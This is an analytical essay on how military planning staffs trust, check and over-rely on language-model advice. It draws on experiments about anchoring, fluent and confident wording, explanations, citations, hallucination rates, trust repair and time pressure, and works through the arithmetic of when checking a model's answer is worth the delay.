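The staff can also draft their own courses of action before reading the model's, but advice can still strongly influence people who have already made a judgment. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI estimate. The average weight of advice was 0.51, meaning they moved about halfway to the AI's figure. The study calls this a moderate anchoring effect, but averaging two estimates is sensible when they are about equally accurate, so the figure alone does not show that the experts relied on the AI too much.

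Two plans are harder to combine than two percentages are to average. A colonel who has announced a bridge crossing can't compromise by moving the crossing halfway to a ford, and may ignore a late warning, much as the West Point cadets mostly kept their first answers. By then the staff may also have finished the annexes. The 101st's staff found a reasonable compromise by having the AI ask questions after the officers had settled on a concept but while they could still change it.

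The best stage for human work may depend on whether a headquarters values creativity or diversity of ideas more. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing* (2026) divided story writing into planning, writing, reviewing and revising, then gave people one of these jobs and AI the rest. The stage people handled changed the results, with a trade-off between the stories' creativity and their diversity as a collection. Other military educators, writing in War on the Rocks about Marine Command and Staff College exercises, also argue that planning teams should redesign their workflow around the model.

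### A trial that would settle it

A convincing trial would vary the anchor at random, as the wheel of fortune did. Experienced planners would first confirm that the ford and the bridge were about equally good places to cross. A model would then write a draft for each site, equal in length and polish, and each staff would receive one at random.

The researchers would also randomise the order of work. Half of the staffs would receive the draft together with the mission, and the other half only after writing two options of their own. Both halves would have the same total time. The measure would be simple:

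anchoring effect = share choosing the ford after the ford draft − share choosing the ford after the bridge draft

If the drafts had no influence, the effect would be about zero. Suppose that among staffs that saw the draft first, 70% chose the ford after the ford draft and 30% chose it after the bridge draft, an effect of 40 percentage points. If, among staffs that wrote their own options first, the shares were 55% and 45%, the effect would be 10 points, and writing options first would have removed three-quarters of the anchoring.

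The researchers should also count the staffs that considered a pontoon bridge, which neither draft would mention. Another group would plan without a model, to show how often staffs think of the pontoon on their own. In a second problem, the draft plan would need more fuel than the brigade had. The researchers would record when each staff noticed the shortage, and whether it then looked for a new plan or patched the old one. This would repeat the situation in the July 2025 game, but with enough teams to compare.

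The researchers would need about 42 staffs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 40-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 320 to show that the order of work cuts the effect from 40 points to 10. Recruiting 320 whole staffs isn't feasible, but a staff college might be able to give the problem to 320 students working alone for an afternoon. The researchers could then run the smaller comparison with whole staffs, because group discussion may lead officers to reject a bad first draft or become more committed to it.

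## What fluent wording, confidence and explanations do to trust

When readers can't check a text, they judge it partly by its style. In experiments, civilians believed a language model more when its answers were longer, sounded more confident or included reasons, even if the answers were wrong. Explanations seem to help mainly when the reader can easily check them. Hardly any of this evidence comes from officers.

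### Why good prose used to mean something

People often take the ease of reading a text, which psychologists call processing fluency, as a sign that the text is true. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond "Made with AI"* that this once made sense, because polished writing took education and effort and so was some evidence of a competent author. Language models make the same polish almost effortless to produce, whether or not the facts are right.

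Tone has likewise become a less useful guide to how much an adviser knows. If a major asks an engineer about a ford the engineer hasn't visited, she will say "probably" or admit that she doesn't know, and the major will send someone to look. Steven Shaw, a researcher at the Wharton School, says in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) that AI "carries few markers of doubt" and rarely says a subject is outside its area.

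Military format also makes text look competent. Several people have usually worked on an order that has the correct five paragraphs and the right abbreviations, such as a captain who wrote it, a major who corrected it and someone who compared the annexes. Officers can therefore reasonably take correct format as a sign of checking, but a model produces the same format without any of those checks.

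*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by an instructor and a student at the US Army Command and General Staff College, describes a small trial there in which two students with AI agents did the same mission analysis as 14 students working in the usual way. The AI's problem and mission statements were clearer, more concise and closer to doctrine than the 14 students', but its briefing lacked elements such as risk assessments because the agents' instructions had not covered them. The article mentions the worry that staffs may uncritically accept "polished, doctrinally fluent outputs". The trial did not test whether anyone did, so it is plausible but unproven that correct format raises officers' trust.

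A model's prose can also hide who wrote a paper. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who helped write an Air Force Research Laboratory paper on the subject, says in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* that it "washes away signals about who the author is". A colonel may know that one captain is careful with numbers and another isn't, but this knowledge is less useful if both hand in a model's prose.

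It is harder to say how much polish alone affects trust. Zhang and colleagues had 81 online participants rate short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some were true and others were fluent inventions, such as an account of silk production under a "Hua Dynasty" that never existed. Judging from the text alone, participants gave the inventions 6.28 on average and the true summaries 5.78, which is not a reliable difference. The study excluded experts on the topics, so the result shows that people who know little about a subject can't spot a good fabrication. But every summary was equally polished, so participants might also have failed to spot fabrications in clumsy prose.

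Other evidence on style is mixed. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), neither the length nor the readability of a chatbot's answers predicted how much it persuaded people, although both varied with the warmth and personalisation that the experiment was testing. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), some readers of research summaries took technical wording as a sign of authority, while others found it a barrier.

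### What people infer from a confident answer

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these give some indication of whether it is right, but users normally see only the words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information is lost to users. Their 301 American participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to exam and trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

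The researchers then measured how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own probabilities scored 75% to 78%, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%. On the multiple-choice questions, people also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Current models are far better, so that overestimate may have shrunk.

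In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the wording. Answers that began "I am not sure" lowered people's estimates, and answers that began "I am sure" raised them. Long explanations raised estimates more than short ones, and short ones more than none. The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, as they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none. Because the researchers varied length and tone and balanced them across questions, these experiments are much better evidence about style than the study of fabricated summaries.

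Steyvers and colleagues also looked at only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's own probability, so that "I am not sure" went with a low probability. People's estimates then followed the model's accuracy more closely, but they did not answer more questions correctly, because they knew too little about the subjects to replace an answer they doubted. An officer who doubts a load limit can call an engineer, so wording that matches the model's probability may help more in a headquarters than it did in this experiment.

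*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also found that participants' confidence in their own decisions was about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI stated high certainty and 5.6 when it stated low certainty. Adding an explanation made no difference to their confidence. The nearest military evidence is the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, in which West Point cadets changed their answers more often for an adviser described as extensively tested. That description was about the adviser in general, so the experiment doesn't show how cadets would react to a confidently worded sentence.

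How cautious a model sounds also depends on the request. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four leading models six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but nothing showed that one caused the other. The models pointed this out in 92% to 100% of answers when the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, but in 7% to 18% when it asked for practical advice. In answers to prompts that asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale for one, they pointed it out only 1 time in 200.

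Staffs often ask for recommendations. Suppose a logistics officer tells a model that night convoys have lost fewer trucks and asks what the brigade should do. The model may recommend moving at night without mentioning that the night convoys might have used safer roads. Okumura found that a one-line request to reconsider the causes restored the caution in 71% to 100% of cases, and a staff could easily make a habit of adding one. However, every scenario in the study deserved caution, so it can't show whether the same request would also produce unwarranted caution about a sound conclusion.

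### Accepting an answer without checking it

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave distinguish this from handing a machine one limited task, as people do with a calculator. Their three main experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

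In the first experiment, 359 people in a laboratory solved seven such puzzles. A third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. People consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 93% of the time and wrong answers 80% of the time. People working alone got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71% right when it was set to give the right answer and 32% when it was set to give the wrong one. They were more confident than people working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

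The 80% figure makes the effect look larger than it is. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one that intuition suggests, and people working alone were wrong 54% of the time, so many of those who followed its advice would have been wrong anyway. If accuracy on puzzles where people didn't consult the chatbot matched that of people working alone, wrong advice still cut accuracy sharply on the puzzles where they did, from 46% to about 19%. The experiment also recorded people's answers but not their thinking, so someone who worked through the chatbot's reasoning and found it convincing would count as having surrendered.

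It was also reasonable to expect a chatbot to get a puzzle right, and Wharton Executive Education accepts that deferring can be rational where AI is more accurate than people. Nobody told participants which answers were wrong before they replied, so the experiments did not establish Washington Technology's claim to its defence readers that users rely on the AI "even when they know it's wrong".

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants, and followed correct advice slightly more often. The experiment can't separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of the feedback, and planning staffs seldom get feedback that fast.

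Feedback may well be the more important of the two. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with a language model that argued for one answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the model that was always wrong did at least as well. Conversations also persuaded people considerably more than a bare statement of the answer, and flattery was the tactic most associated with success. Planners often go back and forth with a model, so the conversations are closer to how they work than the bare statements are.

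Perhaps the most worrying result for a staff is that people who can consult AI are less willing to say "I don't know", even when the AI is usually wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their language model almost always got wrong. In one of the five experiments, people without AI declined 44% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 3% of the time. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 but cut correct answers from 28% to 10%.

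Paying for right answers and fining wrong ones helped only a little. In the experiment where people saw a reminder of the stakes before every question, those with AI declined to answer 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it. People with AI also declined less often when the advice appeared on the screen without their asking for it.

"Unknown" is a useful answer in a headquarters. If the intelligence officer writes that nobody knows how many troops hold the far bank of the river, the colonel will probably send a patrol. If a model supplies a plausible number, the colonel may think the question is settled and not send one. Intelligence officers train to report gaps and have far more at stake than people answering film trivia for ten cents. They may therefore resist this better, but no one has tested whether they do.

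### When an explanation helps

Some researchers expect explanations to protect people, because a reader who sees the reasoning can spot the flaw in it. Others think that reasons mostly make wrong advice more convincing. Both can happen, and much depends on the cost of checking. A sensible reader checks an answer when

chance that it is wrong × loss if it is wrong > cost of checking

Suppose a staff thinks there is a 5% chance that the model's load limit for a bridge is wrong, and that a wrong limit would lose them ten hours. The expected loss is half an hour. If an engineer needs two hours to check the limit, the staff will probably accept it unchecked. An explanation that cites the right page of the engineers' survey could cut the check to five minutes, which would make it worthwhile. But a fluent paragraph about typical bridges leaves the check as slow as before, and may convince the staff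 that the chance of error is only 0.5%. The expected loss then looks like three minutes, so even a five-minute check would no longer seem worthwhile.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and sources separately. The 308 American participants read responses from a fictional model called Theta, then answered difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. The researchers varied whether Theta was right, whether it explained its answer and whether it linked to sources.

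| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct if the model is right half the time | Correct if the model is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

The last two columns are calculated from the results and assume that people would treat a more accurate model the same way. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as calibrated reliance requires. But if the model is right 90% of the time, explanations alone lead to more correct answers than sources alone. Sources are still the safer choice when following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

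Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers accidentally contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. So explanations can expose an error when they contain the evidence and checking it takes only a little arithmetic, but most people still missed or ignored the error.

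Links to sources help mostly if people open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. On questions Theta got wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time when they opened a source and 24% of the time when they didn't. They also took about twice as long when they opened one. Participants chose whether to open sources, so the sources may not explain all of the difference in accuracy.

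Citations can also raise trust when they are irrelevant. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rate their trust in each reply. People trusted replies with random links from other people's questions more than replies without citations, and they trusted replies with relevant links most. Participants checked the citations in fewer than one in ten of the replies that had them.

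The best evidence here for explanations comes from *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), in which 98 people judged 40 factual claims with optional advice in eight styles. Step-by-step reasoning and a plain statement of the key facts improved accuracy most, and the reasoning also encouraged more reflection. But the researchers wrote the reasoning from correct information, so it led towards the truth, and a model's reasoning may not. Each style also had only five claims, so some of the differences between styles may come from the claims themselves. Participants' favourite style, which offered plausible but tangential context, was not among the most helpful, so a headquarters that chooses a display by asking officers which one they like may choose badly.

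### What to show officers

The only military evidence on these questions is the cadets' response to a tested adviser and the Israeli finding that source data removed the gap between trust in a machine and trust in an analyst. Neither involved a language model. Nobody has tested how longer answers, citations or a confident tone affect officers, or whether a model makes them less willing to say they don't know. Officers planning in their own field should be better than the public at spotting errors, because they can check answers more easily. A colonel reading the engineers' annex is more like the participants who knew too little to replace an answer they doubted.

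The evidence is strongest for citing sources. Advice to a staff should link each claim to the exact paragraph of the division's order or the engineers' survey, because checking claims against a list of documents at the end is slow. The staff works from a limited set of documents, so software could at least confirm that the paragraph exists. An officer would still have to read it to see whether it supports the claim.

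The case for showing confidence is weaker. Kim and colleagues summarise earlier studies as finding that some ways of expressing a language model's uncertainty help and others don't. A confidence figure makes sense for a distance or a fuel requirement if it comes from the model's probabilities or its record on similar questions. Steyvers and colleagues note that a model's probabilities have proved more accurate than its answers when asked how sure it is. For the choice between the ford and the bridge, a figure such as 80% would suggest a precision that nobody can check.

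None of these studies tested advice with its assumptions marked. The nearest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who placed a panel beside some summaries showing how many claims had been verified. With the panel, participants rated true summaries 8.08 and invented ones 3.93. With a simple "Made with AI" label, the ratings were 6.70 and 5.04. But the researchers had made the panel always correct. When they built an automatic version, it was barely better than chance at detecting false answers, and a panel that wrongly reports "5/5 claims verified" could be worse than no panel. For now it is probably safer for an officer to mark the assumptions, since mission analysis already requires a list of them.

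Staffs could also ask for shorter drafts. Extra length raised people's trust without helping them judge the answer, and a one-page annex leaves more time to open the sources.

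## What happens to trust after the model makes things up

People rely less on a language model once they learn that it has given them a false answer, but unnoticed errors don't reduce their trust. Officers at a Marine Corps college who knew that models make things up kept using one, mostly for subjects outside their speciality, where they were least able to catch a false answer.

### How often current models make things up

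Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, asks them factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" leaves out the questions a model gets right:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) puts the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

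The 59% is the share of false answers among the questions Astra did not get right, not among all its answers. If a model got 65 of 100 questions right and had a rate of 59%, it would give about 21 false answers and hold back, or answer only in part, on the other 14. The rate also doesn't measure how much a model knows, since a model could reach 4% by declining almost everything. Astra gets more of these questions right than any model except Claude Fable 5.2. But a staff that needs to know where its information has gaps may still be better off with a model that declines to answer when it doesn't know.

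The measured hallucination rate also depends heavily on the test. In September, OpenAI announced a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2% about three hours later, as Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of the page. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate. Days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for the same model, down from 92% for its predecessor. The same model could reassure or alarm a headquarters that saw only one of these numbers.

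### When the staff supplies the documents

Models answer the questions in that test from memory, whereas a planning staff gives the model the division's order and the engineers' survey and asks it to write an annex. Legal work is a closer comparison. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, models receive the source files for jobs such as reviewing a company's contracts before a takeover, and three AI judges check the finished document against those files.

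GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 0.06 material hallucinations per task, or about one in every 17 tasks. A material hallucination is a false statement that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. The highest-ranked models from other companies averaged between 0.36 and 1.68 per task. So this model often guesses wrongly from memory but invented very little when it had the documents, and a staff that rejected it because of the 59% would have chosen badly for this kind of work.

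Astra met about 94% of the requirements, but it met all of them on only 15% of the tasks. Since it invented so little, most of the failures must have come from points it missed or handled badly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a similar result in September from a test using 100 professional documents with 4,592 pages, where the best model satisfied every criterion on 33.2% of tasks. A staff that looks only for invented facts may therefore miss a more common fault, such as a crossing annex that leaves out the engineers' warning about rain.

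A real source can also fail to support the claim attached to it. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that a legal claim is reliable only if its source exists, applies to the place in question, is current, has the status the model gives it and supports the statement. Most of these conditions apply to sources cited in an order. An order might give a bridge's load limit and cite a genuine paragraph of the engineers' survey that describes a different bridge or that a later survey has replaced. Taranukhin and Shwartz cite research showing that legal tools that look up sources before answering make fewer such errors but still make some.

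### How trust falls

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published the experiments that named algorithm aversion. Participants made forecasts, such as how well applicants would do at business school, and chose whether to stake their pay on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had seen the model perform, mistakes included, chose it less often, even when they had seen it beat the person. However, the model was a simple formula, and participants could not talk to it as they can to a language model.

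An obvious mistake may damage trust more than a subtle one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which people thought a model was less accurate if it failed on tasks labelled easy. Judging by easy failures works less well for language models than for people. An engineer who can't add up a column of weights probably can't rate a bridge, but a model may fail at something easy and succeed at something hard.

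Anthis and colleagues tested this with a generative tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Their 577 American participants watched it attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, which were either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. People's stated expectations of AI did fall slightly more after easy errors, which is another case where trust and reliance did not match.

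The bids fell surprisingly little. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would bid 50 cents multiplied by the chance of success, so 27 cents implies a 54% chance and 21 cents a 42% chance. That is a drop of 12 percentage points, while the tool's error rate rose by 40. Participants had reasons to be cautious about drawing conclusions from what they saw, because ten diagrams are a small sample and they had to write the instructions themselves. Still, the drop looks more like a mild adjustment than the collapse in trust that "algorithm aversion" suggests.

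Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern in the conversations they studied. People relied heavily on the language model from the beginning, and good advice did little to increase their reliance, which fell only when feedback showed them that the advice was wrong. In the experiment that compared advisers, the model persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. Past accuracy also affected the model's influence more than a person's. So people may well react more strongly to a machine's record, as Dietvorst and colleagues would expect, but still rely on the machine more overall.

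A staff rarely has anyone to tell it which of the model's answers were wrong, so it mostly learns about the errors its own officers can spot, such as a wrong unit name. These are often the least dangerous. Officers could lose trust in the model over a misspelt battalion name but keep trusting it after it gives a plausible but false load limit.

In the survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 31% of respondents reported a significant loss of trust, some of them probably because the survey had just shown them an example of a hallucination, but only two respondents reported using language models less. Another 11% said they deliberately adjusted their trust to the situation, for instance when making an important decision. None of these studies tested officers, although false answers also came up in the trial by CAE and Dstl.

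### Apologies and a clean record

Most research on regaining trust concerns robots, and its results conflict. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a robot that apologises and takes the blame tends to regain more trust than one that denies the fault, and denial can be worse than saying nothing. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment in which blaming outside circumstances was the most effective explanation. It also cites a study in which no strategy fully restored trust, though the robot kept making mistakes and had little time to recover.

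Repeated errors seem to affect trust more than the wording of an apology. Apologies and promises lose their effect as errors accumulate, and a broken promise does more damage than an apology that promised nothing. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), which used construction-style tasks, found that success raised trust quickly and failure cut it sharply. Apologies improved how people felt about communicating with the robot more than they improved people's view of its competence. After as few as two errors, people became less willing to give the robot work.

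A language model can also correct itself, which is more useful than an apology. But *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), reviewing earlier research on chatbots, explains that a correction can fix a reader's false belief and still lower the reader's opinion of the source. Officers who react this way penalise the model for admitting a mistake, which is the behaviour they most need from it. The review adds that early mistakes can affect the whole relationship. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Han and Ko in which conspicuous errors caused sharp drops in trust that later corrections partly repaired.

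An apology from a language model is weak evidence of improvement. A captain who apologises for a wrong march time has a reason to be careful the next day, but a model can apologise just as well and repeat the error in the next session unless its software or the documents it receives have changed.

A run of good results is better evidence, but it takes longer to build than people might expect. If a staff has checked n answers of the same type and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about

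3 / n

at the usual 95% confidence level. Twenty clean answers are therefore compatible with an error rate of 15%. It would take about 60 to rule out a rate above 5%, and 300 to rule out one above 1%. Only answers that someone actually checked count towards the total. The same arithmetic suggests that one mistake shouldn't shock anybody. If a model gets 5% of its figures wrong, a staff that checks 20 of them has a 64% chance of finding at least one error.

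### Officers who knew about hallucinations

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College teaches mid-career officers to plan operations. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes the college's 2024–25 academic year, when it ran five planning exercises and gave a small number of students a language model tool in four of them. Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer, was on the faculty, and Sofia Cantu, an Army air defender, was a graduate. They drew on student surveys and the vendor's usage records.

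Students used the tool far more early in planning, especially in mission analysis, than later. Chapa and Cantu think this is because mission analysis calls for divergent thinking, or producing many ideas before sorting them. A simpler explanation may be that mission analysis involves the most reading, which a model can shorten, or that the novelty wore off. The few students who kept using the tool in the later steps rated its answers more highly, perhaps because continued use made them better at it. But students who got poor answers may have stopped using it, which would raise the average rating even if no one improved.

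The students knew that language models hallucinate, and Chapa and Cantu believe this made them more likely to use the tool outside their own fields. An Army artillery officer said he was much keener to use it when an exercise made him a sustainment or information planner. He expected it to be better at the basics of an unfamiliar field than at the finer points of his own.

As he assumed, a model probably does make fewer mistakes on basic questions, but he was also much less likely to notice them. Suppose the model is wrong on 15% of advanced artillery questions and 5% of basic sustainment questions, and that he catches 90% of the errors in artillery, his own field, but only 20% in sustainment. In every 100 answers on each subject, he would miss 1.5 errors in artillery and 4 in sustainment, so the use that seemed safer would let through more than twice as many.

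The choice could still be reasonable, since the officer had to fill the post anyway and the model may have known more about fuel than he did. In a real brigade he could ask the logistics officer, who would spot a false figure immediately. The danger is greater in a small headquarters that uses the model in place of the specialist it lacks.

People can use a model less for reasons other than distrust. Chapa and Cantu found that in the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialities and felt little need for the tool, and those who used it often found its answers redundant. They also found that students in small groups tended to put their questions to each other.

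Many students started out enthusiastic but had little experience with generative AI, couldn't get useful work out of it, and soon grew frustrated. A usage log wouldn't show whether an officer gave up because the prompts failed or because the model invented a reference.

These findings are suggestive, but the article gives no figures for use or survey answers. It does not report how many students had the tool or how often it was wrong, and the link between knowing about hallucinations and using the tool outside one's field rests on students' self-reports. Chapa and Cantu recommend that planning teams compare their own analysis with the model's at every step. Such comparisons could also give a staff a record of the tasks on which the model had failed, which the college lacked.

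### What Donovan got wrong

The Army War College did keep something like that record for Donovan. War gamers there used the system for a week in a secret-level game in late May 2025. Wilcox and Pfaff report that it guessed at movement times instead of calculating them. It also could not reason about geography, which made its movement tables even less reliable, since they depend on distance as well as arithmetic. And it did not remember earlier exchanges unless users managed its memory for it, so it learned little from their corrections.

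Knowing this is much more useful than a warning that the model "may hallucinate", because a planner can then use Donovan to summarise an order but work out the march table by hand. The system's lack of memory also affects trust, because an officer who corrected it one day had no reason to expect it to do better the next.

Knowing about the weakness did not protect everyone. In the Pacific game seven weeks later, the players still built on a Donovan plan with the same kind of fault, because it ignored resource limits. Wilcox and Pfaff blame the lack of improvement on the way the Pentagon buys such systems, and add that vendors struggle to get usable feedback from operational users. Many current models can write and run a small program to do the arithmetic, so an officer who learned about Donovan's weakness in 2025 and still refuses every travel time from any model may be relying on an outdated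 lesson.

### Telling useful scepticism from rejection

The Air Force is asking how to get its people to trust AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reported in September that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents would take new doctrine, training and permissions. At a conference that month, Michael Hiatt, technology chief of the directed-energy weapons maker Epirus, talked about "building that trust" for defence against drones, according to Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*. He expects people to take part in the system's decisions at first, but eventually not to. His company has a commercial interest, though, and shooting down drones is very different from drafting orders.

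Comfort is the wrong goal if the system isn't reliable enough to justify it. Luke Cropsey, the general then in charge of the Air Force's battle-management programmes, made a more careful argument in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, published before these discussions. He wanted to keep the uses of AI narrow at first, so that operators would have a "fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like and could check them. The Marine students did nearly the opposite when they used the model in fields where they had no such intuition.

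Scepticism is most useful on the tasks where the model makes the most errors. Suppose a model gets 20% of travel times wrong and 2% of its statements about what the division's order contains. If each check takes two minutes, a staff will find an error about every 10 minutes when checking travel times and every 100 minutes when checking statements about the order, so a staff short of time should check the travel times first. If it stopped using the model for both tasks, it would avoid 22 errors but lose 178 correct answers for every 100 travel times and 100 statements about the order.

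A careful user and an officer who rejects everything from the model may both say that it makes things up, so their general opinion of AI won't show which attitude they hold. Their behaviour after an error should differ. Once the model has given a badly wrong travel time, the careful officer checks more travel times but still uses the ones that prove correct, and keeps using the summaries. The other officer stops using the summaries too. A researcher could see the difference by planting a conspicuous error in the travel times for half of a group of staffs and recording which travel times and summaries each staff then checked, used and discarded.

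An equally important test is whether trust recovers when the model improves. If the headquarters gets a new model and 60 checked travel times turn out to be right, a sceptic whose doubts came from the old model's errors should begin to check fewer figures. An officer who still discards every figure is no longer responding to the model's mistakes, and neither is one who never checked anything and didn't start after the first false load limit.

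## Does time pressure make staffs lean on the model?

Time pressure can give a staff a good reason to accept a model's advice unchecked, but it is unclear whether people under pressure do so. In a British trial with a language model, participants trusted the model less when they were busier, and it distracted them from the task. Reports that Israeli officers approved targets in seconds suggest the opposite, but the Israeli military disputes the reports, and they concern software that lists targets, not a model that drafts plans.

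### When a check is worth the delay

Checking a model's advice takes time that the enemy can use. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI helps leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react" and turns hours or days of work into seconds. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, argues that such systems work inside decision cycles too short for commanders to fall back on experience or the usual procedures. If the software answers in ten seconds and a check takes half an hour, the check slows the headquarters down, so a hurried commander will cut it first.

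Cutting it can be the right decision. The earlier rule for when to open a source compared the expected loss from an error with the cost of checking. In war most of that cost is delay, so a staff should check when

chance of error × loss from the error > length of the delay × loss per hour of delay

Suppose a wrong load limit for the ford would cause 40 casualties in the brigade, and the staff thinks there is a 5% chance that the model's figure is wrong. Using the figure unchecked would then cause two expected casualties. An engineer needs half an hour to check it, and each hour of delay lets the enemy bring up troops who will cause two more casualties. Checking adds one casualty, so the staff should check. If the enemy is reinforcing three times as fast, checking adds three casualties, and the staff should use the figure unchecked unless it thinks the chance of error is above 7.5%. The model's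 advice is the same in both cases, and the staff relies on it more in the second without any bias, because delay causes more casualties.

The rule supports the argument from tempo only when someone is waiting for the answer. During the brigade's 16 hours of planning, the engineer can check the ford while other officers write their annexes. The check delays nothing, so it is nearly always worth making. The argument is strongest in the last hour before the order goes out, but a staff that leaves all its checks until then has created much of the time pressure itself.

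### More recommendations than anyone can read

A high volume of recommendations can have the same effect as a fast enemy. Suppose a reviewer receives 12 recommendations an hour, a tenth of them wrong, and a five-minute check catches 90% of errors. The reviewer can check them all and will approve about one wrong recommendation every eight hours. Now suppose the software improves and sends 60 an hour with the same error rate. The table shows several ways the reviewer could spend the hour, assuming that a one-minute glance catches 20% of errors and that the reviewer never rejects a correct recommendation.

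| How the reviewer spends the hour | Approved | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|
| One minute on each of the 60 | 59 | 4.8 |
| Five minutes on 12 at random, the rest approved unread | 59 | 4.9 |
| Five minutes on the riskiest 12, which contain half of the errors, the rest approved unread | 57 | 3.3 |
| Five minutes on 12 at random, the rest held back | 11 | 0.1 |

If a headquarters receives five times as many recommendations and holds none back, wrong approvals rise to about 40 times as many, even though the reviewer is as careful and sceptical as before. Choosing which recommendations to check helps more than deciding how long to spend on each. Only holding recommendations back keeps errors rare, but it gives up the extra speed. A headquarters that wants every recommendation approved within the hour is therefore accepting the errors, whatever its reviewers think of the software.

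When software offers many answers to one question, a crew may need to check only the one it uses. In a two-week Air Force experiment with serving operators in Las Vegas in mid-2025, two vendors' tools for matching weapons to targets each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Pentagon's own account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Department of War, 2025). Spending a minute on each of one vendor's solutions would take more than 100 hours, but checking one solution per problem would require only about 20 checks.

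All the solutions to a problem may then share a fault, in which case picking the best of 300 doesn't help. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a Space Force general said some options were not viable because the software ignored the weather, for instance by choosing an infrared-guided weapon on a cloudy day.

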